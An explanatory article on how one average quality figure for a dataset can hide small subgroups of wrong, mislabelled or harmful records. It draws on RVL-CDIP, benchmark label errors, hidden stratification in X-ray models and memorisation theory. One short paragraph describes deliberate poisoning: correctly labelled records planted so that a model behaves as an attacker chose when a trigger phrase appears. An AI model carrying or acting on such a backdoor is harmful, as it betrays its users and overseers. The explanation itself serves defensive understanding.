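# When average data quality hides small, harmful subgroups of bad data

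## How can a good average hide a bad part of the data?

In machine learning, data quality means how far the records in a dataset are correct and suited to the task a model must learn from them. Dataset builders tend to report it as one figure for the whole dataset, such as the share of records with correct labels. But errors often cluster in one source, language, type of patient, or annotator's work, and a single figure doesn't show this. A model that learns from such a cluster can fail or misbehave on similar cases while its overall results look good.

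### Training data, labels and test sets

A machine-learning model learns from a large collection of examples, called training data, instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples. Many examples have a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "memo" for a scanned page or "fracture" for an X-ray. Human annotators write some labels, and software copies or guesses others. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, first learn to predict what comes next in ordinary, unlabeled text, so a bad record there is a passage that is garbled, false or harmful.

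In fine-tuning, a developer or customer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some fine-tuning uses preference data, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. The same 5,000 bad records that make up 0.0005% of a billion-record dataset would make up half of a fine-tuning set of 10,000.

To measure how well a trained model works, developers hold back a test set, a group of records that the model never trains on. The European Union's AI Act (*Article 3*, European Commission) describes testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it reaches the market. Developers often get a test set by splitting one collection at random. RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, has 320,000 pages for training, 40,000 for validation (tuning the model during development) and 40,000 for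 testing. A benchmark is a public test set on which many developers compare their models.

### One figure for the whole

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild (2023)* surveys 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that used human annotators, 52% reported agreement, a measure of how consistently different people label the same records. Only 18% gave an estimated error rate, and about a third gave no estimate of quality at all. Neither figure shows where the errors lie. An estimated error rate can also be badly wrong. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, checked a sample and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later team that checked every record found 23.9%.

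Even a perfectly accurate average has a blind spot, and a little arithmetic shows how large it is. Call any part of a dataset whose members share a feature a slice. Let p_g be the share of the records that fall in slice g, and q_g the quality of that slice, say the fraction of its labels that are correct. If every record belongs to exactly one slice, the average quality is

Q = Σ p_g q_g

where the sum runs over all slices. If q_g drops by some amount while everything else stays put, Q drops by only p_g times that amount. A slice with half a percent of the records can therefore never pull the average down by more than half a percentage point, even if every label in it is wrong.

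Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 records has 10,000 wrong labels. In case A, the errors are spread evenly across the dataset. In case B, 3,000 of them are in one subgroup of 5,000 records.

| | Records | Wrong labels, case A | Wrong labels, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Everything else | 995,000 | 9,950 (1%) | 7,000 (0.7%) |
| Whole dataset | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |

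For case B the formula gives Q ≈ 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.993 ≈ 0.99, the same as for case A. The collapse of the slice lowers Q by about 0.3 percentage points, but a slight improvement everywhere else (from 1% wrong to 0.7%) offsets it. In general, if the average error rate is E, the error rate in slice g can be as high as E/p_g, capped at 100%. With a 1% average error rate, any slice of 10,000 records or fewer could be entirely wrong.

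The weights p_g describe the dataset, and a buyer's cases may have quite different weights. If half of a buyer's cases resemble the slice in case B, the error rate for that buyer is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.7%, or roughly 30%.

Real datasets show the same gap. In 2021 Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, reported on volunteers' checks of up to 100 lines per language in several collections of text from the web. One was OSCAR, which then covered 166 languages; the volunteers looked at 51 of them. With each language weighted by its size, 98.72% of the text was correct, meaning real text in the language that its label named. With all 51 languages weighted equally, the figure fell to 87.21%, and in seven languages the volunteers found not one correct line. (They sought out the smallest languages on purpose, so 87.21% is no estimate for OSCAR's languages in general.)

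Small slices are the extreme case, but an average can also hide larger ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a two-year review of every page in RVL-CDIP, a collection with 16 categories of equal size. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate was 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters. Because letters make up only a sixteenth of the data, their errors contribute only about two percentage points to the overall rate.

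One remedy is to report the worst slice next to the average. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) does this for models by reporting worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy in any group, because a method can do well on average and badly on a minority. But nobody can compute this figure for a group that hasn't been recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The term means that the labels do not distinguish meaningful subgroups within the data. In their example, a "lung cancer" label covers several visibly different kinds of tumour.

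### What can be wrong with a slice

A bad slice is a part of the data whose records are wrong, mislabelled or harmful much more often than the rest. These faults affect a model differently, and a check for one can easily miss another.

The fault in case B is concentrated mislabelling. Wrong labels of any kind are called label noise, and scattered noise is the milder form because errors in many directions partly cancel out over many examples. Errors that all go in the same direction teach the model a rule. In RVL-CDIP, 83.9% of the 3,878 "letters" to which Larson and Leach could assign a better category were memos, so a model trained on these pages is consistently taught that certain memos are letters.

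Sometimes the labels are right but a misleading feature is correlated with them. Nearly every page in RVL-CDIP has an identification code that the parties to the lawsuits stamped on it. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, so the codes help predict a document's type. A classifier given only features of the codes sorted 69% of the test pages correctly into 16 categories, compared with about 6% for guessing. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of one published model, Donut, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. A chest drain on an X-ray of a collapsed lung is a medical example of such a feature.

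The two faults can also make each other worse. When the codes were erased, the image models that Larson and Leach trained lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose original label was doubtful or had no clear replacement, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The models had relied on the code where a page's content did not support its label.

A record can contain harmful content, such as abuse, pornography, dangerous instructions or private information, whether or not its label is correct. In CCAligned, a collection of paired translations, Kreutzer and colleagues found pornographic material in 2.86% of the text when they weighted languages by size and 5.30% when they weighted them equally, so it was disproportionately in the smaller languages. In RVL-CDIP, resumes have the most accurate labels of all 16 categories but also the highest concentration of personal data. In an earlier sample,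 7.7% of the test resumes contained a US Social Security number. Because the same category can rank best on one measure of quality and worst on another, it helps to check exactly what a quality figure counts.

In deliberate poisoning, someone adds records to the training data so that the finished model will behave in a way they chose, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. They can make each record look ordinary and even label it correctly, so a check of label accuracy may find nothing.

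Correct but scarce data are a different problem, though they can also lead to poor results on some group of cases. Here q_g is high and only p_g is low, so the remedy is to collect more records, not to clean the existing ones. Scarcity matters because of the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the cases a model is used on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that detects hip fractures and found that it caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. They attribute the gap partly to low numbers, but they inferred this from a pattern of errors and did not retrain the model with more cervical fractures to see whether the gap would close. The same model caught 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, even though these were rarer still.

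### Why the test set may repeat the error

A test set from the same collection as the training data may not expose a bad slice. It is independent only in the sense that the model has not trained on those exact records. (In RVL-CDIP even this is doubtful, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.) The test set has the same weights p_g, so total failure on a slice with 0.5% of the records lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. It often has the same wrong labels too, because the same people or software labelled everything before the split.

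Suppose the developer in case B holds back a random 100,000 records for testing. About 500 come from the slice, and about 300 of those have wrong labels. A model that has learned the mistake is marked correct on all 300, so it scores about 0.3 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that gives the true answers.

Larson and Leach observed this effect in RVL-CDIP. They found a correct category for 1,166 mislabelled test pages and checked how models trained on the original labels had classified them. LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate models, repeated the wrong label on 75.8% of these pages and gave the right one on 15.7%. A much simpler model repeated the wrong label on 56.8%. When they rescored every model against the corrected labels, only LayoutLMv3 and Donut lost accuracy, and these two had scored highest under the original labels.

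They then retrained LayoutLMv3 on data with corrected labels, leaving out pages that fitted no category or more than one. Its accuracy on the test pages, which were also corrected, was 2.7 points above the original score. On 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, it rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, and almost all of that gain came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels had recognised between 16% and 31% of these pages, while the retrained ones recognised 93%. Retraining the same kind of model on altered data is stronger evidence than a pattern of errors, because it shows what the alteration does, whereas a pattern can only suggest that a slice is to blame. The retraining also shows that little of the damage was visible in the original test results.

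Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets, with rates ranging from 0.15% to about 10%. They call it a "fallacy" to assume that test labels are correct, and they too found that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. In the two image benchmarks they studied closely, however, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, and the ranking changed only when the proportion of errors was higher.

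The problem is worse when errors are concentrated in one part of the data. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that developers have long used to compare language models. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, but in virology they found errors in 57 of the 100 questions they checked. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on all 100 questions but tied for first on the 43 sound ones. Small differences decide the order on so few questions, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. The change in that model's score, from 57% to 93%, deserves more.

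Test errors also spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory (2026)* traces faulty items in later benchmarks back to older ones, whose answers the later builders had assumed were correct. Replacing a benchmark does not always help. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised against using SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that had become standard in model releases, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

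### Who the buyers are and what they can see

Below, "buyer" means an organisation that procures a model, a dataset or a service built on either. The AI Act has names for two common kinds of buyer. A hospital that uses another company's X-ray reader is a "deployer". A software firm that builds a product around someone else's language model is a "downstream provider". It may also buy a dataset to fine-tune the model.

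A buyer's ability to find a bad slice depends on what the seller provides. With the whole dataset, a buyer can count and read the records in each slice and, given enough money and computing power, train a model with and without a suspect slice. A sample gives the buyer much less information. A random sample has the same weights as the dataset on average, so 200 records from case B would include an average of one record from the bad slice. If the seller picked the sample, it may include none. Many buyers get only the finished model, often through an online service, and cannot measure p_g or q_g in the training data. They can sort their own cases into slices and measure the model's accuracy on each, but only for slices they have thought to look for.

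## What has medical imaging shown about hidden subgroups?

Labels in medical imaging are often as coarse as "abnormal" or "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), so they don't distinguish many subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem and measured it. They sorted the X-rays in three collections more finely than the labels did and compared a model's results across the subgroups. A longer version of their paper, published in 2020, adds an experiment on ordinary photographs in which they spoiled part of the training data and retrained the model.

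### Four suspected causes and three ways to look

They expected a model to do badly on a subgroup that is rare, is poorly labelled, lacks a misleading feature that most of the class shares, or has subtle features, like a hairline crack compared with a displaced bone. Training then tends to produce a model that does well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. One subgroup can have several of these problems, so you can't tell from an accuracy gap alone which of them is responsible.

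They used three methods to find such gaps. In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set. The results are easy to interpret, but the work is slow and covers only the subgroups the experts thought of. In error auditing, a radiologist reviews the model's mistakes and looks for something they have in common. This can reveal a subgroup nobody expected, but a dangerous one may be too rare to notice. In clustering, an algorithm groups the test images by the features the model computed from them, and a person inspects the groups with the most errors. This works only if those features separate the subgroup from the rest. None of the three methods requires relabeling the training set.

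### Gaps in three X-ray collections

The results use two measures. Sensitivity is the share of a condition's cases that the model flags. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the model flags an image. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

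| Task and measure | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Result in subgroup | Result overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Subtle fractures | 6% | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| | Cervical fractures | 13% | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Limb X-rays (MURA), AUC | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| | Metalwork | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Pneumothorax, AUC | With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
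| | Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The hip-fracture model looked nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.994. But when a radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance, the model's sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle fractures and for cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These differences come from few cases, since the model missed about four of 38 subtle fractures and seven of 81 cervical ones. The subgroups' AUCs also did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so the gap in sensitivity may depend on the threshold. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the X-rays without a fracture, the model caught every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones.

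*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites two studies of chest X-ray models in which race groups had similar ranking performance but different error rates at a shared threshold. The error rates may differ because a single threshold doesn't suit every group.

The second collection, MURA, has X-rays of arms and hands that radiologists marked "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. A radiologist later re-read a set of them and sorted the abnormal ones by type. The original radiologists had marked as abnormal 92% of fractures and 85% of cases with implanted metalwork, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease (worn joints, as in osteoarthritis). A model trained on the original labels did worst on degenerative disease, with an AUC of 0.76. Rarity can't explain this, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three.

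Poor labels are a likely cause of the MURA gap, since many worn joints were labelled normal in the training data. Visibility clearly matters too, because the model detected metalwork best of all, even though metalwork was rarer and less accurately labelled than fractures. Metal is bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, while worn joints can be hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not correct the labels and retrain the model, so the role of poor labels is unproven. They doubt that this gap would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or surprising. They also suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, so labels drawn from routine work would be least reliable for those findings.

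### The chest drain

The pneumothorax result came from an error audit. A radiologist reviewing a published model's mistakes on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let out the air trapped around the lung. The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. When the model flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in images with drains and 60% in images without.

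A drain means that someone has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so detecting it again does little for the patient. Hospitals would want an automatic reader to catch untreated cases, which can be fatal. At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the negative images, the model missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without. A hospital or regulator that looked only at the overall figure would mostly see how the model performed on treated patients.

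Clustering partly recovered the same split without any drain labels. In the group of images with few errors, 84% had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many. On MURA the method failed, since degenerative disease made up 12% of one group and 8% of the other. (Later clustering methods, such as the one in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), also try to improve a model's results on the worst subgroup.)

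The gap could also arise because untreated collapses are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this possibility in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* by looking separately at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. They tested eight foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad collections and then adapt to particular tasks. Before fine-tuning, two of the models detected 97% and 96% of the small collapses when a tube was present, but none of the eight did better than guessing when there was no tube. Fine-tuning raised the detection rate without a tube to 72% in one model and 59% in another.

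These collapses are all small, so size can't explain much of a difference that large. The cases without a tube weren't harder to locate either. When the researchers had models outline the collapsed area, the best one did poorly on both groups but slightly better where there was no tube. The models could also have learned the shortcut from the data, since 77% of the smallest pneumothoraces had a tube, compared with 11% of the images without pneumothorax. This is good evidence that the models use the tube, but it still rests on a pattern of errors, and Li and colleagues did not retrain the models on images with the tubes removed.

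The gap is not always so wide. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found that one foundation model had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. But the group with drains included 1,692 images with pneumothorax and 10,494 without it, and the presence of a drain doesn't distinguish between them, so the small gap does not rule out a shortcut. Software assigned the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and the researchers found visible drains in images that it had marked as having none.

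One team did retrain a model after hiding a misleading feature, in this case markers rather than drains. X-rays often carry small markers that identify the radiographer or distinguish left from right. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that Paul Yi and collaborators trained models on MURA with these markers visible and with them covered. Covering them raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.857. A model given only the markers reached 0.638, better than chance, so the markers carried information about the diagnosis. The gain from covering them is an average over the whole test set and may conceal a larger gain in some subgroup.

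### A commercial model without the gap

In a later study of pneumothorax, a model performed almost equally well across subgroups. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial reader trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled a test set of 2,557 examinations. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, in which trapped air pushes the chest organs to one side. In patients without a drain, the AUCs were 0.986 and 0.998.

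Seah and colleagues had decided that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. The largest drop in any subgroup was 0.013, for simple pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in patients who were lying down or half sitting. Of the four subgroups they examined, this was the only one without its own label in the training data. They call this circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help, but they note that a collapsed lung is also harder to see in a patient who is lying down.

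The paper appeared in BMJ Open. Annalise.ai, the company behind the product, funded it, and nine of the 11 authors were employed by or seconded to the company. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests. Harrison.ai, which now markets the product, presents the study by Seah and colleagues as evidence on its website.

Commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat, but the design also has limits. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 simple and 39 tension cases had no drain. The study shows that a model can detect pneumothorax well without a drain in the picture, but not that detailed labels were the reason, because the researchers had no otherwise identical model trained on the single label "pneumothorax" to compare it with. They suggest that the model may have done well in every subgroup because it was so accurate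 to begin with.

### Where the wrong labels fall

Reading a hundred thousand X-rays by hand is expensive, so the builders of CXR-14 used software to extract the labels from radiologists' written reports. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, describe one systematic error this causes. A radiologist writing up a follow-up scan may not repeat a finding that everyone involved already knows about, and the software then records the finding as absent. These errors affect patients who return for further scans, so they can produce a bad slice even if the software reads every sentence correctly.

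The evidence that such errors concentrate in particular groups of patients is mixed. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* reports that software reading clinical notes made errors about the primary diagnosis at rates that differed significantly by patients' race, though radiology reports may be different. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examines CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection that marks some findings as uncertain. These marks were not concentrated in any patient group, and the paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the model's uneven performance. This is weak evidence, because a label can be wrong without being marked uncertain, and only a second reading of the images would show how the errors are distributed.

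Breast MRI allows a more direct check because MAMA-MIA, a collection of 1,506 breast cancer cases, has two outlines of each tumour, one by experts and one by software. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared the two and found that the software's outlines were less accurate for younger patients, even after allowing for where the data came from. By one measure, younger patients got a high-quality outline about 70% as often as older ones. Anyone who trains a model on the software's outlines therefore has worse labels for younger patients.

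Hospitals tend to record age, sex and race, but a model may fail most in groups defined by other features, which a check of demographics alone would miss. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined several patient and image features together in mammography. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed cases.

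### What happens when researchers change the labels and retrain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their suspected causes on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a model on the broad labels only, then gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label and retrained. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell only from 87% to 82%. Mislabelling a quarter of the dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins by only five points. When the researchers instead removed three quarters of the pictures and left the remaining labels intact, accuracy fell by 19 points on mountains and 14 on dolphins. Mislabelling and scarcity can therefore each cause a hidden gap, but the damage done by the same share of wrong labels can vary widely between subgroups.

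The medical version of this experiment shows when the damage from bad labels stays within one group. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. A model can tell perfectly which manufacturer's machine produced an image. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories, then retrained the models.

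When the label errors were in Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the collection, sensitivity on those images fell from 92% to 75%. It stayed at about 91% on the other two manufacturers' images. In a test set with the same mix of machines, overall sensitivity would drop by only about 0.6 percentage points. False alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which suggests that the model's scores for those images had shifted down. On a chart of error rates, this would look like a poorly placed threshold, so an apparent threshold problem can be caused by label errors.

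Sensitivity barely changed when Stanley and colleagues instead put the errors in a randomly chosen third of the images, a group that no model could recognise, and set the threshold on correctly labelled images. When the images used to set the threshold had the same errors, sensitivity fell to about 83% in all three random groups. The worst result came when the errors were in a recognisable group, the Hologic images that made up 89% of the collection, and the threshold was set on mislabelled images. Sensitivity on the Hologic images then fell from 92% to 52%. It was 90% when the threshold was set on correctly labelled images.

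*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment on several medical datasets, in which a quarter of one group's positive cases were labelled negative. When the group was hard to recognise from the image, the retrained models lost no significant accuracy, because they could learn the right answer for the mislabelled group from everyone else. The easier the group was to recognise, the more accuracy they lost. This makes the suspicion about MURA more plausible, since worn joints look different from other abnormalities, but it remains an inference until someone corrects those labels and retrains the model.

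In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. The two sets of outlines in MAMA-MIA made it possible to test errors that arose on their own. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained one model on the experts' outlines and another on the software's, with equal numbers of patients from three age groups. They compared both models' results with the experts' outlines using the Dice score, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The model trained on the experts' outlines scored 0.730 for patients up to 40 and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 0.040. The model trained on the software's outlines scored 0.680 and 0.746, a gap of 0.066.

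Bad labels thus appear to have widened the gap by about two thirds, from 0.040 to 0.066, but there was a gap even with expert labels. Tumours in the younger patients were larger and more varied, and giving every age group the same mix of easy and hard cases hardly narrowed it. The exact size of the increase is also uncertain. In another run, the researchers swapped in the software's outlines only for older patients whose outlines were good, and the gap was 0.057, which they regarded as no meaningful change from 0.040.

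Testing against the software's outlines also distorted the measured age gap. For the model trained on expert labels, the gap appeared to be 0.056, compared with 0.040 against expert outlines. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different distortion in MRI scans of the neck. They scored one model's output on 76 scans against expert outlines and against a second model's outlines. With the second model's outlines, the average Dice score rose from 0.897 to 0.973, and the difference between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. Yet 11 of 63 statistical tests now showed a significant difference, up from none, because scores within each group varied much less.

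Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so they tended to make the same mistakes, and their agreement looked like accuracy. The neck collection's machine-made outlines also came from a model trained on the expert ones. A developer who trains on the expert outlines and tests on the machine-made ones will therefore tend to get a score that is too high.

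## When do rare or mislabelled cases make a model fail?

The CIFAR-100 retraining described above produced hidden gaps in two ways, by mislabelling a subgroup and by removing most of its pictures. Both effects start from the number that training tries to reduce. The loss on a record measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all records. If L_g is the average loss in slice g, then

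L = Σ p_g L_g

which has the same form as the formula for average quality. A slice with 0.5% of the records has a weight of 0.5%, so a change that helps the other records a little can outweigh one that helps the slice a lot.

Waterbirds is a standard research dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land, so a model can get most answers right from the background alone. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training reaches an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 62.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

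As training continues, the loss on common cases approaches zero, and most of the remaining loss comes from records that don't fit the general pattern. A large network has enough parameters to reduce that loss too, by memorising those records individually. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image and text models typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels even when they get only 50% to 80% of test cases right. Networks also fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, after researchers replace every label with a random one. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. A developer therefore can't tell from a low training loss whether the model has learned the right rule for a slice or memorised its records, including any wrong labels.

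### Why memorising single examples can help

Feldman argues that accurate models may need memorisation. Textbooks usually treat it as a defect, because fitting an odd or mislabelled record seems to do nothing for new cases.

Feldman treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subgroups (species, poses, settings), a few common and most rare. He assumes that a model can't do well on a subgroup until it has trained on at least one member, and that training on one member improves its predictions for the others. In a long-tailed dataset of n records, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these single records come from subgroups that make up about 1/n of all cases, so memorising one of them can raise accuracy by about 1/n. Others come from subgroups so rare that another member may never appear, so memorising them gains almost nothing. No algorithm can tell the two kinds apart from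 a single record, so it can get the gains only by memorising the nearly useless records as well.

Each gain is tiny, but a long tail offers a great many of them. Feldman's main theorem puts a lower bound on the cost of passing them up:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single records the model gets wrong)

Here τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)], where α is the frequency of a subgroup and E averages over the possible frequencies. This ratio is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once among n records, because the chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). If hardly any of the data comes from subgroups with frequencies near 1/n, τ is negligible and a model loses little by not memorising.

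Feldman gives the example of 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/n. A model that doesn't fit these single records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

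The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a lone record is mislabelled, nothing else in the dataset reveals the mistake, so a model does best to fit the label if it is more likely to be right than any alternative. If the mislabelled record is in a well-populated subgroup, correctly labelled records nearby indicate the true answer, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. This protection is lost in a bad slice, where most of the similar records share the same wrong label and a model can learn the error as a general rule without memorising anything.

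### What Feldman and Zhang measured

Feldman also gave memorisation a definition that researchers can test:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on record i after training with it] − Pr[correct on record i after training without it]

"Correct" here means the model outputs the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. A score near 1 means the model can't predict the label from the other records.

Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (images of handwritten digits). They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, so for any image they could compare networks trained with it to networks trained without it. They used the same networks to estimate influence scores, which measure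 how much one training image affects accuracy on one test image.

Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. These images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
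|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, they also retrained the model without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, but from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 affected test images. Those images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall, so accuracy on the other test images hardly changed. This retraining shows directly that deleting a small number of unusual records can make a model fail on similar cases while barely changing its average accuracy.

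Some of the effect comes from how people assembled these datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4, fewer than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. The networks also memorised many more images than visibly helped them. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and at most one in 18 of them had a clear effect on any test image. Under the theory, the others could either help with cases missing from the 10,000-image test set or be useless.

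Later work supports the theory but limits where it applies. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a penalty that prevents memorisation on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In larger classes, the penalty sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes didn't. The test is crude because a penalty that strong may also interfere with other kinds of learning. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting results from language tasks by Zheng and Jiang, but warns that memorisation may do harm when many labels are wrong and that some of the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization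 Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model with new combinations of them.

### A long-tail failure on the road

Driving also has a long tail of rare situations. A car follows a lane all day but may meet a particular arrangement of cones, trucks and workers only once. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reports that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

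In November 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

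A low crash rate is consistent with the ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure and the crash rate there is 50 times normal. The overall crash rate would rise by only about half a percent. A count of injury crashes would also exclude every incursion in which nobody was hurt.

The DMV acted on what the cars did, and its stated grounds don't link these failures to training data. A shortage of construction closures in the training data could explain them, but so could an outdated map, a sensor problem or a badly designed driving rule. To show that the data was responsible, Waymo would have to publish an analysis of the fault, or retrain the system with more closures and show that the problem went away.

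### Scattered and concentrated errors

Networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, another network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

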